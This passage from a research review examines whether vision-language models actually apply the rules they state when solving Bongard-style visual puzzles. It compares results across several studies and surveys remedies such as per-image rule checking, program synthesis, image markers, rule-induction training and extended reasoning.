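A simple calculation shows how pooling could produce the gap. It doesn't come from any of the studies, and its accuracies are assumptions.

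Suppose a model reads each drawing correctly with probability 0.75, and its errors are independent. If the true rule separates the two sides, a reading matches the drawing's side 75% of the time. If an unrelated rule separates them, a reading matches 50% of the time, by chance. Each match multiplies the odds for the true rule by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. On average, nine of the twelve readings match, which gives odds of 1.5^9 × 0.5^3, or about 4.8 to 1.

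For any accuracy p, the expected log-likelihood in favour of the true rule is

12 × [p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)].

With p = 0.75, this is 12 × 0.131 = 1.57, and e^1.57 is again about 4.8.

| Accuracy per drawing | Typical odds for the true rule over one rival | All twelve drawings right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.02% |
| 75% | 4.8 to 1 | 3% |
| 90% | 83 to 1 | 28% |
| 100% | 4,096 to 1 | 100% |

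At 90% accuracy, the model would have strong evidence for the right rule but still misclassify at least one drawing in most puzzles. Noisy checks can therefore produce the gap even if a model checks its rule on every image.

Some of o1's results don't fit the idea that it infers the rule by pooling its readings of all the drawings. In problems 14, 18 and 96, it stated the rule in every attempt but classified only half of the drawings correctly. That is no better than chance, so pooling those readings couldn't have pointed to the rule.

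Pooling could still explain o1's result on problem 18 if o1 detected more of a neck in the left-hand drawings than in the right-hand ones, but not enough in any one drawing to say it had a neck. It would then have given all twelve drawings the same label and got six right, while a comparison of the two sides would still have revealed the difference. The published scores don't show whether o1 gave every drawing the same label.

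Problem 8, where the figures are on the right or the left, is harder to reconcile with pooling. Most models classified its drawings perfectly. Pooling their readings should have favoured the position rule by thousands to one, yet none of these models stated it. Even when the prompt offered ten pairs of rules including the right one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never picked it, and o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked it once in three attempts.

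A model that checked each of the ten pairs against each drawing should have found Problem 8 one of the easiest puzzles. Problem 8 is thus the best evidence in these results that models don't check rules image by image. But the models chose the rule from one sheet showing all twelve drawings, then classified the drawings one at a time. Each figure's position within its frame may have been harder to judge on the sheet, where the frames were small.

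### Choosing from ten rules or a hundred

The multiple-choice results seem to support elimination. The table gives the number of problems, out of 100, for which each model found the right pair of rules, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | In its own words | From 100 pairs | From ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
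| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

Both lists contained the right pair, so the shorter one helped only by removing wrong pairs. Wüst and colleagues ask whether the models had understood the concepts or just had fewer options to eliminate, but do not settle the question.

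In problem 16, which shows spirals, models seem to have chosen the answer by elimination. Six of the eight picked the spiral pair from ten options in all three attempts, although no model had stated the rule and most labelled the directions no better than chance. The results for problem 18, which shows necks, are similar. GPT-4o, o1, Claude and Qwen2-VL picked the right pair every time, but none of them classified more than half of the drawings correctly.

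However, a shorter list would also help a model that pools weak readings, because there would be fewer wrong rules that could beat the right one by luck. Suppose the model counts how many of its readings agree with each rule and picks the rule with the highest count, breaking ties at random. Suppose also that each wrong rule agrees with half of the drawings by chance.

| | Right from 100 pairs | Right from ten pairs |
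|---|---|---|
| Pooling, 75% accuracy per drawing | 23% | 60% |
| Pooling, 90% accuracy per drawing | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 68% |
| o1 | 57% | 91% |

GPT-4o averaged 76% on single drawings, and its scores are close to the first row. o1 averaged 77% but scored more like a model with nearly 90% accuracy. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since both models read some puzzles perfectly and others at chance, and many wrong rules are easier to dismiss than the calculation assumes. Still, it means the jump from 57 to 91 isn't enough to tell whether o1 eliminated rules by topic or weighed evidence from every drawing.

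*Bongard-RWR+* found a similar contrast with 5,400 puzzles made from realistic generated images of Bongard's concepts. InternVL2.5 picked the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from sixteen. But when it had to assign a new image to one of the two sides, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, who made the puzzles, suggest that choosing from a list lets models eliminate implausible options, whereas assigning an image requires a deeper understanding of the concept.

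The assignment task didn't name the concept, though. InternVL2.5 may have failed because it couldn't come up with the rule without a list, not because it couldn't apply it. All four models in the study scored poorly when they had to write the concept in their own words.

A general impression of the whole set is unlikely to explain at least one current model's success. Xu and colleagues rejected any puzzle in which simple statistics, such as the number of objects or how often one attribute appears, perfectly separated the two sides. For rules that join two conditions, they also included scenes that met only one of them on the side that doesn't fit the rule. GPT-6-Sol still chose the right rule for 84% of the new combinations. It must have used fairly specific details of the scenes, unless the wrong options were easy to dismiss. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, proposed those options for some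 puzzles, although the researchers screened them.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

If a model's answers don't depend on its stated rule, it should sometimes answer correctly after stating a wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, checked for this before developing a training method called MMInduction. They wrote the correct rule for each of 200 visual puzzles from the MMIQ collection. Three strong models then read each VLM's reasoning and voted on whether the VLM had found the rule. The table shows the results for puzzles presented without solved examples.

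| Model | Both right | Right rule, wrong answer | Wrong rule, right answer | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 1.2% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.8% | 1.1% | 18.2% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.5% | 4.4% | 17.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 16.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.1% | 0.3% | 22.3% | 73.3% |

All five models gave a right answer with a wrong rule more often than a wrong answer with a right rule. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with a wrong rule, as did 85% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

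Most of the correct answers that models gave with a wrong rule were probably lucky guesses. GPT-5.4, Claude and the two Qwen models were right 21% to 24% of the time when their rule was wrong, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Gemini was right 33% of the time, so it may have had another way of finding answers, or the judges may have rejected some rules that were good enough.

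The table also shows how often recent models answered wrongly after finding the right rule: about 3% of the time for Gemini, 5% for Qwen3.5-397B, 18% for Claude and 22% for GPT-5.4. These rates are well below those for Bongard's drawings, but here each model wrote its rule and answer in one response and made only one choice per puzzle.

The older study *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) required models to produce the answer themselves, so guessing can't explain its results. In its text-only tasks, a hidden rule changed one list of digits into another. The rule might, for instance, replace the first two digits with the sum of the last two. After seeing five examples, each model had to write the rule in one task and give the output for a new list in the other. With lists of three digits, GPT-4o wrote the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right output 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5,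 the figures were 44% and 79%.

Li and colleagues traced many of the right outputs to similar examples. Under the rule above, 3, 3, 7 becomes 10, 10, 7. A model given this example can get 11, 11, 7 from 3, 4, 7 by adjusting the earlier output, without inferring the rule.

To test this, they measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference at any position, and controlled how close the examples were to the new list. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the right output for lists of five digits after seeing five examples.

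| Examples | Right outputs |
|---|---|
| All within a distance of 1 from the new list | 84% |
| Chosen at random | 66% |
| All differing by more than 1 at every position | 49% |

The 49% shows that GPT-4o didn't depend entirely on close examples. But after it had answered one question correctly with close examples, it was usually right about other new lists nearby and much less reliable about distant ones.

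GPT-4o's accuracy on lists also fell, from 76% when it answered directly to 56% when prompted to write a rule and apply it. But it did better on Vaishnav and Tammet's photographs when it summed up the rule first. A rule such as "a group photo at a wedding reception" is easy to put into words, while a rule about digits fails if one position is wrong. Whether a model benefits from following its own rule seems to depend on how well it can state the rule.

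In the classification task by Wüst and colleagues, the model saw one drawing at a time, so similar examples can't have helped. Langenfeld and colleagues raise a related concern, that a stated rule may not govern the model's predictions. For example, the stated rule might separate spirals from other shapes while the predictions rely on some accidental cue. They prefer rules written as programs, because running the program produces the label and shows the intermediate steps.

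### People who know a rule and don't follow it

People can also know a rule and sort by something else. In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, Allen and Brooks (1991) gave people a simple rule for dividing drawings of invented animals into two groups and let them practise. Later, people often misclassified a new animal that closely resembled a practice animal from the other group, even though the rule clearly determined its group.

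Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996), in *An Age-Related Dissociation Between Knowing Rules and Using Them*, had three-year-olds sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then told them to sort by another, such as shape. Many kept sorting by the old feature, even though they could answer questions about the new rule correctly.

In both experiments, the researchers gave people the rule, so the errors can't have come from a rule inferred from a vague impression. This weakens the argument that a model would have classified the images correctly if it had reasoned from its rule. Similarity or habit can override a rule that a person knows, and something comparable might happen in a model. However, a model that sees one drawing in a new conversation has no earlier sorting to continue and no practice drawings to compare it with.

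### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by moving one drawing to the wrong side. A model that strictly checked its rule against each drawing would find that the true rule no longer fits, or would point out the exception. A model working from a general impression would state the same rule as before and probably not mention the drawing. If the model pooled evidence across the drawings, with 90% accuracy on each, the typical odds for the true rule would fall from 83:1 to about 14:1, so it would usually still choose that rule but with less certainty.

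Some collections accidentally include puzzles whose official rule does not fit every image. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) lists labelling errors in Bongard-OpenWorld. For example, the positive images in a puzzle about living rooms with wooden floors include a dining area and a staircase. A model that gives the official rule for this puzzle without mentioning the staircase has probably not checked every image.

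*Bongard-RWR+* includes puzzles that deliberately give each side two images, one that human reviewers had accepted as showing the concept and one they had rejected. Averaged over lists of two to sixteen options, accuracy at choosing the concept was only 4 to 9 points lower than on puzzles with two accepted images per side.

This looks like evidence against strict checking, but many of the rejected images probably still showed something of the concept, since the two reviewers agreed on only 77% of the images. If the rejected images had carried no information, even a pooling model with 90% accuracy per image would have lost about 27 points. The list also always contained the intended concept, so a model could choose it as the best available option even after detecting that some images didn't fit.

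In text, a broken example lowered accuracy far more. Li and colleagues altered one of three examples so that it violated the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% at writing the rule and from 66% to 15% at giving the output. At least in that setting, the model clearly used the individual examples. A general impression is less useful for inferring an exact rule about digits than for describing a set of photographs, and one bad example in three is a large share.

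More images should keep helping if a model combines its readings of individual images, but a few should be nearly enough if it needs only a general impression. *Bongard-RWR+* varied the number of images per side and asked models to choose from sixteen concepts, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Model | Two per side | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 46% | 54% | 46% | 58% | 62% |
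| Qwen2-VL | 37% | 41% | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Next | 18% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18% | 17% | 18% | 19% | 18% |

Only InternVL2.5 clearly benefited from more images per side, and it improved less than expected from pooling information across images. A pooling model with 90% accuracy per image would choose correctly about 45% of the time with two images per side, much like InternVL2.5, but about 89% of the time with six, where InternVL2.5 reached 62%. The other three models hardly improved, so they apparently got most of the information they used from the first few images.

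Part of the shortfall may come from the images. The researchers selected each set for variety, and two very different images are easier to find than six. Similar images also tend to produce the same errors, so they add less evidence than the calculation assumes. In a separate comparison, InternVL2.5 chose the right concept for 62% of the most varied puzzles and 50% of the least varied ones. Varied images would also help eliminate wrong rules, since a set that shows only trees leaves "nature" as a possible rule.

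A third test would have the model record the relevant property of each drawing before it states the rule. For problem 6, it would write down the number of corners in each of the twelve drawings, then say what separates the two sides. If the model infers the rule from this list, mistakes in the list should lead to mistakes in the rule. If it regularly gave the right rule after a list that contradicted it, the rule must have come from something other than the list.

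Wüst and colleagues prompted the models to describe every drawing in detail before deriving the rule, so the saved answers may contain much of the evidence. Someone would have to take the problems that o1 solved and count how often its descriptions, where it wrote any, fitted the rule it then gave.

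## Methods that make models apply their rules

If a model states a rule without applying it to each image, the obvious remedy is to make it do so. Researchers have also had computer programs apply the rule, drawn marks on the images, trained models to work from rules, and given models more time to reason. Whether each remedy works is evidence about which step was going wrong.

### Checking every rule against every image

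Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, generated pictures of animals with odd combinations of features, such as a horse with snake scales and tiger stripes. They showed a model one animal that fits a hidden rule and one to five that don't, then asked whether a new animal fits. The rule always concerns a single feature (shape, texture or pattern).

The researchers tried asking for direct answers, step-by-step reasoning in a single response, and a procedure that splits the task into separate requests. In this procedure, the model describes the examples, proposes up to five rules, and answers yes or no to whether each rule is true of each example. It then answers whether the rule that fits the most examples is true of the new animal.

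The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on animals that fit and on animals that don't. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step in one response | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.1% | 59.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.0% | 54.0% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.0% | 53.6% | 60.1% |
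| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.5% | 52.1% | 60.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped three models and hurt the other three, while separate checks helped all six. These results fit the idea that models don't reliably check their rules unless a prompt makes them. The checks may not account for all of the improvement, though, because the same procedure also makes the model describe the images and consider several rules.

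Misreading the images is one reason the scores stayed below 70%. When Ogata and colleagues supplied the true rule and a written description of the new animal, 13 of 16 open models scored 100%. When they replaced the description with the picture, 14 of the 16 scored between 72% and 88%. Applying a rule such as "has tiger stripes" takes almost no reasoning, so most of those errors probably came from misreading the picture.

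Two late-2026 models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 71.4% and 74.8% when they answered directly. They reached 88.6% and 90.4% when the prompt specified that the rule concerned exactly one of the three features. Some of that gain comes from ruling out combinations of features that could also fit the examples.

### Letting a program apply the rule

Vision-Language Programs (VLP), the system introduced in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, leaves the model only the job of describing images. It works in four steps:

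1. The model looks at the labelled examples and lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "birthday cake", "candles" and "lit".
2. It describes each image with those words, which gives a list such as "birthday cake; candles, colorful".
3. A search algorithm combines the words with functions such as "this object exists", and with "and", "or" and "not". It runs each resulting program on the lists.
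4. The program that sorts the most examples correctly becomes the rule, and the computer runs it on the description of a new image.

When several programs do equally well, the search prefers those with more distinctive words. The weight of a word is

(n₊ / N₊) × n₊ / (n₊ + n₋),

where N₊ is the number of images that fit the rule, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of fitting and non-fitting images that the word describes. A word that describes all six fitting images and three of the others gets a weight of 6/6 × 6/9, or 0.67.

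In one puzzle, a model working alone proposed that every fitting image contained candles, but an image on the other side contained them too. VLP found a program that required both a birthday cake and candles. The computer runs every candidate rule on every description, so a rule that contradicts the examples loses to one that fits them better.

The table gives balanced accuracy at classifying new images, averaged over five open models. The last column shows the smallest and largest change for any one model.

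| Test set | Example of a rule | Model alone | With VLP | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | Carrying a surfboard | 64.3% | 72.9% | +3.6 to +17.2 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | A lighthouse by the sea | 63.0% | 64.2% | −3.3 to +8.3 |
| Bongard-RWR | Round objects | 50.1% | 53.3% | −0.5 to +6.7 |
| COCOLogic | A dog or a car, but not both | 75.0% | 77.5% | −7.8 to +9.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | A small metal cube and a small metal sphere | 48.5% | 75.2% | +16.1 to +40.0 |

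The largest gain came on CLEVR-Hans3, where rules combine several properties of several objects. This gives a model many chances to pair a size with the wrong shape, whereas a program matches properties to objects without error. But the dataset has only three rules, with 20 test images each.

On Bongard-RWR, the models stayed close to chance even with VLP, though VLP did solve some of the puzzles. For one about round objects, Qwen3-VL alone proposed a rule about abundance, while VLP found "round" and classified both test images correctly. For many of the other puzzles, the descriptions presumably left out the property that the rule depended on.

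A control experiment in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* gave the models the same structured descriptions as VLP but no program search. They averaged 57%, compared with 60% when given the images and 69% with VLP. The descriptions alone didn't help, although one of the five models often got stuck and gave no final answer. Since the search both finds the rule and applies it, the result doesn't show whether the models had trouble finding the rule or applying it.

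Programs can also amplify errors in a model's readings. Ogata and colleagues passed each model's own readings of the animals to a program that eliminated every feature also found in an example that didn't fit the rule. For 12 of 16 models, this was less accurate than answering from the images. One misread animal could eliminate the right feature. The program reached a single rule in only 45% to 70% of the puzzles, and the researchers counted the rest as wrong. When the program guessed in unclear cases instead, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.3%, compared with 67.1% from the images. VLP similarly tolerates some errors, because it accepts the best program even if some examples contradict it.

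### Fitting a threshold to the examples

Some rules need a threshold that is hard to guess. In Bongard's problem 11, the figures on one side are elongated and those on the other are compact. A common measure of compactness is circularity, 4πA/P², where A is a figure's area and P its perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square 0.79, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide 0.50. A program can calculate this score exactly, but it still needs a cutoff below which a figure counts as elongated.

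Langenfeld and colleagues built a verifier that finds such numbers from the puzzle itself. Given a rule and ten labelled drawings, the model writes programs that measure something in the image and leave the threshold open within a plausible range. Bayesian optimisation then tries 15 values, using the results so far to choose the next, and scores each by the share of the ten drawings that the program classifies correctly.

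If a program doesn't reach a perfect score, the model revises it once. The best programs that score at least 0.9, or nine drawings out of ten, then vote on a new drawing. If no program scores that high, the model reasons in words from the rule and the labelled drawings.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings classified correctly, reasoning in words | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Drawings classified correctly, programs only | 72.7% | 82.1% |
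| Drawings classified correctly, both | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| Problems solved by the model alone | 24 of 99 | 44 of 99 |
| Problems solved with the full system | 31 of 99 | 51 of 99 |

Programs alone were no better than words on average. For Claude, programs raised accuracy on spatial rules from 74.4% to 79.2%, and programs and words together reached 81.5%. On rules about number, programs alone lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 75.6%. A program can compare two positions exactly, but counting often requires dividing each drawing into parts in a different way. GPT-4o's programs did not help with spatial rules, probably because GPT-4o was worse than Claude at writing programs.

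Claude's programs scored 93.1% on size, compared with 97.2% for words, even though one would expect fitted thresholds to help with "large" and "small" too. The difference is only about three drawings.

With the full system, Claude solved 51 problems, more than the average person's 47. The increase from 44 to 51 doesn't isolate the effect of the programs, because the system also generated twelve candidate rules for the verifier to choose from, and the earlier brainstorming results suggest that having more candidates helps by itself.

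The rules the verifier chose include the direction of the spirals in problem 16 and the triangles in problem 96. In problem 6, where the triangles are much plainer, the two raters disagreed about Claude's answer, which added that a corner points up or down. In problem 75, where a triangle lies on the inner or outer side of an arc, the model never proposed the right rule, so the verifier couldn't select it.

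### Marking the image

Another remedy is to add marks to the image that help the model keep track of what it is looking at. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, made 200 scenes for each of five tasks and tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, on the scenes with and without marks. The marks were numbers, grey shading or grid lines, and they didn't reveal the answer.

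| Task | Helpful marks | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one kind of shape | A number on each shape | 6.0 to 17.5 |
| Ordering clocks by time | Numbers on the dials | 8.5 to 25.0 |
| Ordering shapes by size | Shading inside the shapes | 4.0 to 11.0 |
| Ordering shapes by size | Grid lines | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Predicting where a figure ends up after several moves | Grid lines | 2.0 to 5.5 |

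Shading helped every model a little in the fifth task, ordering angles by size. The marks had to suit the task. In the counting task, adding numbers to the images raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average, while shading raised it by 1.7 and grid lines lowered it by 4.1. Numbers helped Qwen3-VL models of every size from 2 to 235 billion parameters, so larger models still had the problem.

On the unmarked counting scenes, GPT-5.4 mini mostly referred to shapes by vague positions such as "on the left side", and in one example it counted the same ellipse twice. When the shapes were numbered, 86% of its answers used the printed labels. This is good evidence of a binding problem, because the shapes hadn't changed.

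The clock results are less clear because dial numbers made the clocks easier to read as well as easier to refer to. The share of clocks that Claude read correctly rose from 10.6% to 28.6% with the numbers added. Chen and colleagues present the gap between stating a rule and applying it as separate from perception, but their marks seem to help with both.

Models can also add the marks themselves. Chen and colleagues gave a GPT-5.5 agent instructions and a script for drawing them on street maps. The agent used them on 57 of 100 tasks, and its overall score rose from about 76% to 80%. This approach might help with Bongard problems that require counting, but numbering the figures is unlikely to make a neck easier to recognise.

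### Training a model to find and use the rule

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to work out a rule from solved examples and then apply it. In one task, the model must infer a hidden arithmetic operation from a few pictures with answers.

The researchers created training data by having a larger model caption the images and a text-only model work out the rule and the answer from the captions. They kept only solutions in which both the rule and the answer were correct. They trained the small model on these solutions, with the images restored, and on some simpler material. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format, regardless of whether the stated rule was correct.

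The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of tasks. The prompting figures combine the published averages for the two collections the tasks came from.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 49.7% |
| Untrained, prompt asks it to think first | 22.7% |
| Untrained, prompt includes worked solutions | 31.4% |
| Untrained, prompt asks for the rule and then the answer | 40.3% |
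| Trained on direct answers | 60.1% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning only | 68.2% |
| ERIM-3B, with the full training | 72.3% |

Asking the untrained model for a rule made it less accurate than letting it answer directly, evidently because it couldn't produce a good enough rule. Training fixed this, and reinforcement learning alone, without examples of correct rules, accounts for about 18 of the 23 points of improvement.

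Li and colleagues also report that models with more accurate rules gave more accurate answers. Because they compare averages, their results don't show how often ERIM-3B misapplied a correct rule. The training may mainly have taught it to find better rules, which would fit the MMInduction tests, where models seldom failed after finding the right rule. Practice at stating rules also doesn't necessarily help a model apply them. In the RuleForge experiments by Xu and colleagues, teaching a model to explain rules did not improve its scene programs.

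### Giving the model more time to reason

In STEMBIND, thinking mode lowered both rule accuracy and full accuracy for all ten models. Other results from 2026 are more mixed, but they also suggest that longer reasoning is a poor way to correct misread images.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared 12 open models with and without thinking. Thinking lowered average accuracy from 29.2% to 20.2% on a task about volume and from 55.8% to 48.4% on one about visible floors, although it helped on some other tasks. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear relation between the length of the reasoning and accuracy on tests that mainly require perception.

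*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 85 questions involving tasks such as following a rope through its crossings or counting closed loops in a tangle. Each question includes instructions, so the model only has to follow them. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve even at 31 times the cost per question.

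GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% with the image removed, so without reasoning it got no measurable benefit from the image. These tasks are an extreme case, because the researchers designed them so that no short description in words would be enough. A tangle of rope, for example, is much harder to describe than a triangle.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on 125 interactive visual tasks. Models that wrote more while thinking tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.75). This doesn't show that thinking more hurt performance, since weaker models wrote almost as much on easy tasks as on hard ones. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of four models, only some improved.

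Models may also continue reasoning after they have what they need to answer. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) trained a small detector to predict from a model's internal state when its answer was ready, and stopped the reasoning at that point. On two general visual question-answering tests, this shortened the reasoning by 79.1% and 74.5% and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

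A program can replace much of this reasoning. On COCOLogic, GPT-5 scored 78.5% at high reasoning effort, while its non-reasoning version scored 81.8% with VLP and used about 15% as many tokens. On CLEVR-Hans3, the scores were 65.0% and 68.3%, a difference of two images. Qwen3-VL was an exception on COCOLogic, scoring 81.8% with thinking and 78.8% with VLP. Each comparison comes from a single run.

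### Costs and limits

VLP usually needs fewer tokens than a long chain of reasoning, but it is slower than asking the model for a direct answer, which took 6 to 21 seconds per puzzle. The model has to answer several requests about every image, so the running time grows with the number of images.

Its programs can use only what the descriptions contain. Kimi-VL produced malformed lists for about 13% of the COCOLogic images. InternVL3-8B listed "small" and "large" as relevant words for CLEVR-Hans3 but often left them out when it described the objects. A program can also fit the examples for the wrong reason. For "carrying a surfboard", the programs found with 12 or 20 examples checked for "holding" but not for the surfboard, which was included only with 100 examples.

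Some rules can't be written in VLP's language. It originally had no functions for spatial relations, so it couldn't express "triangle above circle", the rule in Bongard's problems 36 and 37. The researchers showed GPT-5 the language and ten drawings from problem 36, and GPT-5 added functions such as "above" and "below". VLP then solved both problems, but two puzzles with the same rule are a very small test.

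Code that works on clean drawings often fails on realistic pictures. Zhang and colleagues let three agents write and run image-processing code. Using code helped, as Python had helped o3 in the ConceptARC tests by Beger and colleagues, but the best agent, based on Claude Fable 5, still solved only 50.6% of the questions. In one maze, the code labeled a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the route although its annotated image showed the mistake. Each question took the agents 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63, while people needed about half a minute.

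Researchers also measured many of the reported gains on the same families of puzzles they used to design their methods. Langenfeld and colleagues gave the model example programs from a set covering 59 Bongard problems, several of which share a rule. Li and colleagues trained ERIM-3B partly on simple arithmetic and an extension of CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Its tests include CLEVR scenes and hidden arithmetic operations.

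The researchers inspected VLP's failures on CLEVR-Hans3 and then changed its language to fix them. Adding questions about size brought one InternVL3 model to 96%, and removing two misleading colours raised Qwen3-VL's score by 13.3 points. These results show that a person can find and repair a faulty program, but they don't measure how well the repaired system would do on unfamiliar puzzles.
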